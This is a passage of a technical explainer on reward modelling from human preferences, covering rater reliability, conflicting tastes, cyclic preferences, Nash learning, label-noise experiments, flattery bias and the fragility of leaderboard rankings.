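Chen, Bennett and colleagues gave each rater a reliability parameter in 2013, in a model called Crowd-BT. The chance that rater k picks A is

ηk × logistic(sA − sB) + (1 − ηk) × logistic(sB − sA)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At η = 0.5 the rater's answers are random and don't affect the fitted scores. Below 0.5 the rater picks the worse response more often than the better one, so the fit counts each answer as evidence for the response the rater rejected. The model can estimate η without an answer key if raters judge overlapping sets of responses, because an unreliable rater's choices will often contradict the scores based on other raters' choices.

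Reversing a rater's answers makes sense if the rater has misread the buttons, but not if they have different preferences. Suppose 80% of raters pick the longer response nine times in ten, and the other 20% pick the shorter one nine times in ten. Crowd-BT can give the minority an η near 0.1 and count most of their votes for short responses as votes for long ones. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would count each vote for the response the rater chose.

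Another approach multiplies the gap by a rater's ability β, so that the chance of a correct answer is logistic(β × gap). Errors then become rare on easy pairs, whereas an unreliable rater in Crowd-BT still makes them. Sun and colleagues used this form to show that the share of correct labels depends on both the rater's ability and the spread of response quality. If the scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, a rater with β = 1 is right on 67.5% of random pairs. Doubling either β or the spread of the scores raises this to 77.8%. An analyst who sees more errors in one project than in another therefore needs to check that the responses were equally far apart in quality before blaming the raters.

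### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what happens when the data omit something that influences the choices, such as who the rater was. They proved that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

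The result follows from the way the model matches win totals. If every pair appears equally often, the response with the higher average win rate has more wins, and the fit must give it a higher score to match them. This can produce an odd order. In an example from their paper, raters value three responses as follows:

| Response | Value to raters | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
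| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

The 10% who dislike B are among the 40% who get nothing from A. Each rater always picks the response they value more, so A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A has the highest average value and would win a majority vote against either of the others, but the fit puts B first because B beats C so often. With C's score set to 0, A's score is 1.03 and B's is 1.17.

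| Pair | Raters' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

The order also depends on how often the developer has raters compare each pair. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split between the other two pairs, the model scores A 0.31 above B, although the raters are the same. If raters never see C, the gap is 0.41. A developer could therefore change which response a reward model scores higher just by adding weak responses to the data.

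Raters can exploit this. The 60% who love A could put it first by choosing C over B, even though they prefer B. B's win rate would drop to 35% and C's would rise to 55%, both below A's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, though it only matters if raters know how the developer will use their answers and care about the result.

Average value isn't obviously the better goal, because it requires putting different people's satisfaction on the same scale and lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be dangerous. Choices alone also don't determine the average. If A were worth only 3.1 to its supporters, its average value would fall to 1.86, below both B and C, but every rater would still make the same choices.

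#### Finding the groups

An analyst might hope to fit separate scores for each group of raters, with w as the share of raters in the first group:

P(A beats B) = w × logistic(gap for group 1) + (1 − w) × logistic(gap for group 2)

If each anonymous rater judges only one pair, the data may not be enough to work out what share of raters holds each ranking. Suppose half of all raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same splits occur if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though everyone's second choice is now A instead of B. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so there are five independent shares to estimate, and the pairs supply only three percentages.

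A single ranking of all three responses from each rater would be enough to distinguish the populations, which is why the result in Raheja and Pochhi's survey requires rankings. Having the same person judge all three pairs would also work if the developer recorded who gave each answer.

Recording a characteristic of the raters also helps if their preferences vary with it. Petrova and colleagues knew participants' ages, so they could estimate scores for different age groups, and they found that age was the main demographic source of disagreement. Their method can't find a division among raters that doesn't match any characteristic they recorded.

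#### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, a response has a mean m and a standard deviation v, and A beats B with probability

Φ((mA − mB) / √(vA² + vB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with no correlation between the two impressions. A response that divides raters should get a large v.

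The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on both its helpful and harmless parts has no information about which criterion a rater used. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Training labels | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
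|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, using the bottom 1% of the distribution | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling the spread alone put the harmful response ahead more often than using a single score did. Judging each response by the low end of its distribution improved the results, because this penalises responses that do badly on either of the two criteria. For HH-RLHF, a developer could instead train a separate model for each criterion, because the dataset records which one each rater used. The method is more useful when raters have interpreted the same instructions differently and nobody has recorded how.

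### Preferences that run in a cycle

No set of scores can fit a cycle, because the score differences around any loop must add up to zero. If a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, every response wins half of its comparisons. The model then gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a rater who tossed a coin.

#### Separating the ranking from the loop

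Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, divide any set of preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they can't. They developed the method for comparisons with numerical results, but the arithmetic also works on the log-odds of choices. For three responses, the cyclic part is the average gap around the loop:

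c = (gAB + gBC + gCA) / 3

Subtracting c from each of the three gaps leaves gaps that add up to zero, and those are the linear part.

Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Suppose the linear part puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2. Adding a cyclic part of size c changes these gaps to 1 + c, 1 + c and 2 − c. Strong stochastic transitivity fails once c exceeds 0.5, but the preferences form a cycle only once c exceeds 2, when C beats A more often than not.

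Ordinary slips can also produce a cyclic part. The rater in an earlier example firmly ranked the responses A, B, C but pressed the wrong button one time in ten on every pair. The gaps around the loop are then 2.20, 2.20 and −2.20, so c is 0.73. A model with a cyclic term will describe this rater's choices better than the Bradley-Terry model, even though the rater's preferences are transitive.

#### Positions instead of scores

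The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues can place a cycle of responses around a circle, and with enough dimensions it can represent any set of pairwise preferences. Some other models do this by processing two responses together, but they need a separate calculation for every pair, and their results can change when the responses swap places. The general preference model processes each response once, and swapping two responses only reverses the sign of the gap between them.

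Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in this approach. In two dimensions, a response beats only those in the half of the circle on one side of it. If three responses form a cycle around the whole circle, no fourth response can beat them all, however good it is. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of them, some cycle exists that leaves no room for an overall winner. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

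gap = (rA − rB) + cyclic term

An excellent response can then have a score r high enough to beat every member of a cycle.

#### Choosing what to say when there is no best response

A richer preference model still leaves the question of what the chatbot should write. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no highest score to aim for. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes training a model of pairwise preferences and then finding its Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a way of answering that no other beats on average. In mathematical terms, the developer chooses the policy π, meaning the chatbot's probabilities of giving each response, that maximises

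the lowest value of P(π beats π′) over all rival policies π′

In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. A rival that always answered A would beat B 70% of the time, lose to C 70% of the time and draw against A, so it would win half the time overall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the term "von Neumann winner" for such a policy. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes Nash-MD, an algorithm that converges to the equilibrium of a preference model that includes such a penalty.

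The approach also changes the result when there is no cycle. In the example with A, B and C, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so Nash learning would always choose A, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model would favour B. Nash learning's choice doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the preference model has learned the percentages accurately. But Nash learning doesn't account for how much people value each response either, so it would still choose A if A were worth only 3.1 to its supporters.

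Liu and colleagues see a further advantage for minorities in Nash learning. They proved that, without a penalty and with no exact ties, a chatbot trained this way varies its answers whenever no single response beats all others by majority vote. Training against a reward model without a penalty tends to produce only the highest-scoring response. However, if 60% of people prefer a short answer to every alternative, the Nash-trained chatbot will give the short answer every time, and the other 40% will never get what they want.

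### Do the richer models predict human choices better?

Zhang and colleagues report that their model consistently outperformed a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the designated better response in each pair. Huang and colleagues report that their own model outperformed both on the benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2. They highlight the example of a 1.23% gain with the small model Gemma-2B-it.

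Those tests provide little evidence about cycles. A single pair of responses to a prompt cannot contain a cycle, and neither can a prompt with a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues highlight their model's results on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, which covers questions with several equally good answers. Handling ties is useful, but it doesn't require cyclic preferences. The benchmarks also mostly test whether models recognise an answer that the benchmark makers consider better, rather than how people divide over contested pairs.

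Experiments with finished chatbots don't fill the gap. Huang and colleagues' chatbot won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjustment for length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. AI judges rather than people decide the winners on both benchmarks. The researchers introduced a new training method along with their preference model, so some of the improvement over earlier chatbots may come from the training method.

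The models do have a clear advantage on artificial data with cycles. Zhang and colleagues' model achieved the near-perfect result mentioned earlier, and Huang and colleagues' model learned faster and more accurately than Zhang's when the data mixed cycles with a ranking. But artificial data can't show how common cycles are in human preferences.

Even a real improvement in predicting human choices could have causes other than circular preferences. In the example with A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the majority's choice correctly on two of the three pairs and gets A against B wrong. A general preference model could get all three right, and would then predict 70% of individual choices correctly instead of 63%. No rater in the example has circular preferences, and neither does the majority. The gain comes from mixing raters with different tastes.

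A more flexible model may also fit noise. According to Singh and Davidov, the linear part of the preferences between K responses has K − 1 free parameters and the cyclic part has (K − 1)(K − 2) / 2. For ten responses, the linear part has 9 and the cyclic part has 36. To address this, they look for the smallest set of three-way loops that explains the cyclic part, while Zhang and colleagues limit the number of dimensions.

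To test whether cycles explain an improvement, a researcher could collect the repeated choices among three responses described earlier and hold some back. The researcher should then compare the cyclic model with a model that includes slips and with one that has several groups of raters, each with a consistent ranking. If the cyclic model predicted the held-back choices better than both of these, and not just better than the basic Bradley-Terry model, that would be good evidence of real cycles.

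### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds. To pick the best of several responses, a reward model has to put them in the right order, but it doesn't have to give accurate choice probabilities. Any function that preserves the order of the true scores would pick the same response as the true scores themselves. Sun and colleagues proved that a model that agrees closely enough with raters' choices will also order most pairs correctly, provided that raters are right at least half the time and become more accurate as the gap between the true scores grows.

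If only the ranking of responses matters, reward models can be trained without the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from a response alone, whether it had won or lost its comparison, and used the prediction as a score. They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs with six base models and the two parts of HH-RLHF. An existing reward model replaced the human raters, with errors that were more common when the responses were closer in score. The researchers then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and evaluated the pick with the original reward model.

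The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifiers' performance dropped less, and at a moderate error rate they also outperformed the Bradley-Terry models when there was less data. The simulated raters made exactly the kind of errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how easily they learn from noisy data, not from more realistic assumptions about the raters. The experiment had no conflicting tastes or cycles, so it can't show how either method would handle them.

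The defence is convincing for picking the best of several responses, but less so for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps matters. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard result that, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original chatbot, the best policy is proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the original chatbot is equally likely to give two responses and β is 0.5. With a score gap of 1, training makes the better response 7.4 times as likely as the other. If slips have shrunk the gap to 0.78, it becomes only 4.7 times as likely. The chatbot still favors the better response, but it gives the worse one more often than it would have without the slips. A developer can lower β to compensate, but no single β will restore all the gaps, because slips shrink large gaps more than small ones.

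The argument also assumes that there is a true order to recover. When raters want different things, a developer has to decide what makes one response better overall. Average value, majority vote and average win rate can each give a different answer. A Bradley-Terry fit uses a form of average win rate, weighted by whichever pairs happen to be in the data.

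## How much signal reaches trained models and rankings

A reward model that always identified the better response would still seem to make mistakes, because developers usually test it on labels from fallible raters. If 75% of the test labels are right, a perfect model scores 75%. More generally, suppose the model is right with probability a, the labels are right with probability c, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

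measured accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If 75% of the human labels are correct (c = 0.75), a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 70% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 65%. The ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a five-point difference in measured agreement. If raters share a mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, a model that has learned the same mistake can score above 75%.

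Differences in taste also limit accuracy, even when nobody makes an error. If raters split 60–40 over a pair, a model given only the two answers can't predict a random rater's choice correctly more than 60% of the time. The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average share of raters who choose the more popular answer. A model that is also given the rater's identity can exceed this ceiling, but only if the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

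### Predicting choices in the HUMAINE study

Prolific has tried to find such a ceiling. The company sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in how well software can replace human judgement. Its *The State of HUMAINE* covers a later run of the study that Petrova and colleagues described, with 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models up to June 2026. Each participant talked to two anonymous models and picked a winner.

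The researchers measured features of each conversation, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, and added quality scores from a language model. From these they predicted the winner correctly about 66% of the time. They then tried to improve on that:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tuning, recalibrating or dropping the noisiest rating | Within half a point |
| Using general numerical representations of the text | Accuracy of only 59% |
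| Testing on raters who weren't in the training data | None |
| Having a language model read both conversations, in some cases with the rater's past reasoning | About one point |
| Sorting raters into hidden preference groups | None |
| Adding features suggested by a language model and scored without knowing the winner | 1.4 points worse |

Prolific doesn't claim that the other 34% is noise, and plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice. If the 34% came entirely from people wavering, they would repeat between 55% of their choices, if every choice were equally uncertain, and 66%, if each were either certain or a coin toss. Provided people don't remember their answers, a rate above 66% would mean that better prediction is possible, though the predictor might need to know a lot about each person. In the earlier study, ten people repeated 68% of their choices, and probably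 about 83% when they named a winner both times. That study was small and used a different task, but it is a reason to doubt that prediction accuracy can't exceed 66%.

A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' answers to Prolific's five rating questions. This figure measures how closely each person's answers go together, not how well anyone could predict them. Prolific thinks its match with 66% is probably no coincidence, but that argument is weaker than it looks. If every participant picked a favourite by coin toss and gave it top marks on every question, the 65% would rise to 100% while prediction accuracy stayed at 50%.

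The 66% accuracy also depends on which models people compare. Prolific found prediction easy when there was a clear winner and hard when the two conversations looked similar. If the leading models become more alike, accuracy could fall even if the raters don't change. In experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model reached 72.6% accuracy on the helpful part of HH-RLHF.

### Flipping labels on purpose

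To test how much random error a model can tolerate, researchers swap the winner and loser in some of the training pairs. If they swap a random fraction f of the pairs, the better response still gets most of the votes until f reaches 50%, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2f. Averaging out the added noise takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as much data, at least for close pairs.

| Labels flipped | Labels right, if all were right before | Labels right, if 75% were right before | Lead that remains | Data needed |
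|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 6 times |
| 40% | 60% | 55% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 55% | 52.5% | 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | No amount is enough |

A developer with plenty of data should therefore lose little when few labels are wrong and a great deal when the share of wrong labels nears 50%, and most experiments find roughly this. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and the researchers concluded that all four datasets were fairly robust. The models' predicted choice probabilities also moved towards 50%, which made them more realistic on one dataset, where the original model had been overconfident.

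Expressing a model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy understates the loss, because guessing alone scores 50%. If the best accuracy is 70%, a model that has learned nothing still reaches 71% of it. A model that reaches 78.9% of it scores 55%, so it has lost about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing. One that reaches 95.4% scores 67% and has lost about a sixth.

Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF and tracked the margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. The margin halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% flipped for one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy, initially about 67%, fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and reached chance at 50%. Wu warns that a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the damage.

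Some of that contrast follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Randomly flipping 25% of training labels halves a small score gap, and flipping about 15% halves a gap of 3, even if the model still ranks every pair correctly. Smaller gaps matter in reinforcement learning but not for picking the best of several responses. The measured fall in accuracy understates the damage because the test labels contain errors too. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, the measured fall of 4.5 points corresponds to a real fall of nine. With 30% of training labels flipped, the smaller model also reversed its preference on a fifth of the test pairs.

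Wu estimates that 10–15% of the training labels were already wrong before any were flipped. Random error at that rate would not by itself explain the dataset's 63% agreement. If the rate was instead 25%, as estimated earlier, flipping 16.3% of the labels would raise it to 33%, and flipping 32.6% would raise it to 41%.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a reward model's scores to define the correct answer to each comparison. They trained small language models to summarise posts and to answer helpfully, then measured each model's win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its responses above those of the model it started from. Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30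 points. Training still improved the models at 45% noise but made them worse at 50%.

Newer experiments fit the same pattern. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy declined steadily as researchers flipped 10–20% of its labels, and fell to chance when they flipped 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracies of 76% and 63% on two benchmarks after replacing half the training labels with random ones. Random replacement is less drastic than flipping the same share of labels, because a random label is correct about half the time.

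More comparisons can make up for random errors, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a large reward model in place of raters and added Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and used each to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. The improvement in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicted.

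The reasoning behind the theory is fairly simple. With M comparisons, a developer learns about at most 2M responses. If quality follows a normal curve, the best of 2M responses is on average no more than

√(2 × ln(2M))

standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and only 5.2 for 300,000. According to the fitted curve, gaining as much again as the models gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. An ordinary logarithm fits the noisy results about equally well and puts the figure at 150 million. The theory also implies that developers should select from more responses only as their data grows. Otherwise the selection increasingly favours responses that the reward model overrates.

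### Errors that more data does not remove

Random flips don't represent bias well, because they cancel out over many pairs and bias doesn't. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 53% of the time. This bias would be hard to detect in a hundred comparisons, but a reward model trained on a hundred thousand would learn it quite precisely.

Prolific found that, allowing for the overall strength of the models, each standard deviation of extra flattery multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.12, which raises an even chance to 53%. The same increase in how well the response achieved the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.28, which raises an even chance to 56%. Longer responses had no advantage.

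Optimisation can enlarge the apparently minor effect of flattery. If a reward model learned exactly these two effects, and flattery varied independently of achieving the user's goal, choosing the response it scored highest out of 64 would raise goal achievement by 2.1 standard deviations on average and flattery by 1.0. The typical chosen response would be more flattering than 84% of the candidates. Without the allowance for model strength, the odds ratios are 1.49 for goal achievement and 1.33 for flattery, and a reward model that learned them would raise flattery by 1.4 standard deviations.

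These estimates depend on a language model's scores for flattery. A taste for flattery also may not be an error, since some people may want encouragement. Collecting more votes of the same kind won't settle whether a developer should reward flattery.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: random label flips, errors that were more likely on close pairs, and random error added to the scores. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. None systematically favoured a trait such as length or flattery, so the result doesn't show that the type of error is unimportant in general. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests something closer to a real bias, flipping labels according to length to create a false preference for short responses.

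Errors can also concentrate on certain pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score margins, the reward models lost nearly all their signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins did much less damage. This is surprising because close pairs should carry little information: if raters favour one response by 55% to 45%, reversing the labels changes its share by only 10 points, compared with 90 points for a 95–5 split. Wu suggests that the models learn mostly from close pairs, but the result needs repeating with other data. The experiment also adds more error than careless rating would, because Wu reversed every close label, while a rater who guesses gets half of them right.

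Wu also had reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the training labels flipped, the choices were no better than random, as expected, because the labels no longer contained any information. But this reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so they did not reveal the failure. It had come to favour longer responses, even though the flipped labels no longer did. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the choices, so any biases in those labels would have counted as quality.

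### Whether people prefer the trained models

People's judgements of the finished models are the most direct evidence that enough signal reaches them. In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred summaries from a model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The smaller model had clearly learned something from the comparisons, although raters agreed with one another on only 72% of pairs.

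Rater error can make a model's advantage look smaller than it is. If raters identify the better summary 75% of the time, even a model that always wrote the better summary would win only 75% of comparisons. By the formula for measured accuracy, a win rate of 61% would mean that the model wrote the better summary 72% of the time, and a win rate of 43% would mean that it did so 36% of the time.

In 2022, raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, an earlier model of the same size, 85% of the time, an even more lopsided result. This figure overstates what the comparisons contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations that people wrote. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

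In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, and compared each with a version trained only to imitate preferred responses. One method used a reward model to choose the best of 20 responses, and the other was DPO. The table gives win rates for the standard versions of both methods, with preference labels flipped in addition to any errors already in the datasets.

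| Model and method | Data | No extra flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Same | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Same | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | HH-RLHF | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Same | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
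| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | HH-RLHF | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Same | Summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Seven of the eight win rates were still above 50% with 40% of the labels flipped. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, only 55% were right after the flipping. Losses designed for noisy labels generally did better. However, the judge was GPT-5 rather than people, so the results show that its preference for the trained models survives the noise, but not that users share that preference. The models are also far smaller than commercial chatbots.

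### How many votes a ranking needs

A ranking also averages out random error, but it often has to detect much smaller differences. The table shows how many decisive votes between two models give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. A gap of 400 points on the Elo scale means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning.

| True win rate | Gap on the Elo scale | Votes needed |
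|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many votes. Ties add to the total, so if 30% of voters call a tie, detecting a 52% win rate among the rest takes about 7,000 votes. Votes from the same person may not be independent, which would raise the number further. But a leaderboard can use each model's results against other opponents, so the two models need not be compared directly that often.

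Even a large study can leave some doubt about first place. Petrova and colleagues put the probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of their 28 models at 95.6%. Prolific's newer leaderboard groups models into statistical tiers so that readers don't make too much of small differences in rank.

More votes don't make a ranking valid for everyone. Prolific found that participants' age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of how they judged, yet some families of models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Both can be true because knowing that a group chooses a model 52% of the time instead of 50% barely helps predict one member's choice, but the difference equals 14 Elo points, which can be several places where scores are close.

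Some biases matter less for rankings than for training. When Prolific adjusted its leaderboard for flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new order had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. If every model gained equally from flattery, the ranking wouldn't change, but a reward model trained on the same votes would still learn to reward flattery.

### How few votes can change first place

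Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model without the most influential votes. The search can miss smaller sets, but the researchers checked that each reported removal changed the ranking.

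| Data | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena case, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and removing two votes moved the second-placed version into first. In those votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising losses like these have an unusually large effect because they fall further below expectation. If the fitted model gives a chatbot a 90% chance of winning, a loss is 0.9 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 in an even contest.

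The researchers chose the two votes, out of 57,477, for their effect, and removing two at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The finding mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied for first place. In 5,000 even contests, chance alone typically moves the number of wins by about 35, and a lead that depends on two votes is well within that range.

The basketball result suggests that unreliable raters aren't the main cause, because that ranking was almost as fragile even though games have a definite winner. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it uses experts and carefully designed questions. A simpler explanation is that it compared only six models, some of them far apart in quality. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close.

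Careless votes can make close rankings less stable. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. On average, that much noise reduces a 55% win rate only to 54.5%, so the models that moved were probably already close to their neighbours.

### One answer on many pairs, or several on fewer

A developer who can afford 15,000 answers could buy one answer on each of 15,000 pairs or three on each of 5,000. Taking the majority of three answers gives more accurate labels, but only a third as many. If errors are random, a label that is right with probability c is worth roughly (2c − 1)² of an error-free label, by the same rule as for flipped labels.

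| Each answer is right | One answer on 15,000 pairs is worth | Majority of three on 5,000 pairs is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 1,350 error-free labels | 950 |
| 75% | 3,750 | 2,360 |
| 90% | 9,600 | 4,460 |

One answer per pair is better than three in every row. At 75%, it is worth about 1.6 times as much and covers three times as many prompts. The calculation assumes that new pairs are free. If obtaining a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as an answer, as it might when experts write the prompts, three answers per pair become the better choice at 75%. A developer who already has three answers per pair should use the split as well as the majority, because a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

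For a large dataset, the choice may hardly matter. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that doubling their summarisation data raised accuracy by 1.1 points. At that rate, 1.6 times as much information would add about 0.7 points. The pairs a developer buys can matter more. On a broader set of tests, Shen and colleagues found cases in which 10,000 comparisons from one dataset produced a better reward model than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

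Rater agreement alone is not a good guide to which pairs to keep. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels and one chosen at random. In the original data, 22 raters split evenly on one pair of summaries, while the vote on another pair was unanimous.

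The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced clearly the least accurate. The high-agreement model's scores matched expert ratings best on a summary's faithfulness to its source, while the mixed-agreement model's scores matched best on coherence and coverage of the important points. The researchers didn't compare collecting one answer per pair with collecting several, and each set was small, but the result is a reason not to train only on unanimous pairs.

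Developers still need several answers per pair to find out whether raters are split and how high a reward model's test score could be. If each answer is right 75% of the time, a perfect reward model scores 75% when tested against single answers and 90% against the majority of five. Without repeated answers, a developer whose model scores 70% can't tell whether it is nearly perfect or could still improve a lot. A sample of pairs is enough for this. With two raters on each of 1,000 pairs, a developer can estimate agreement to within about three percentage points and buy single answers for the rest.
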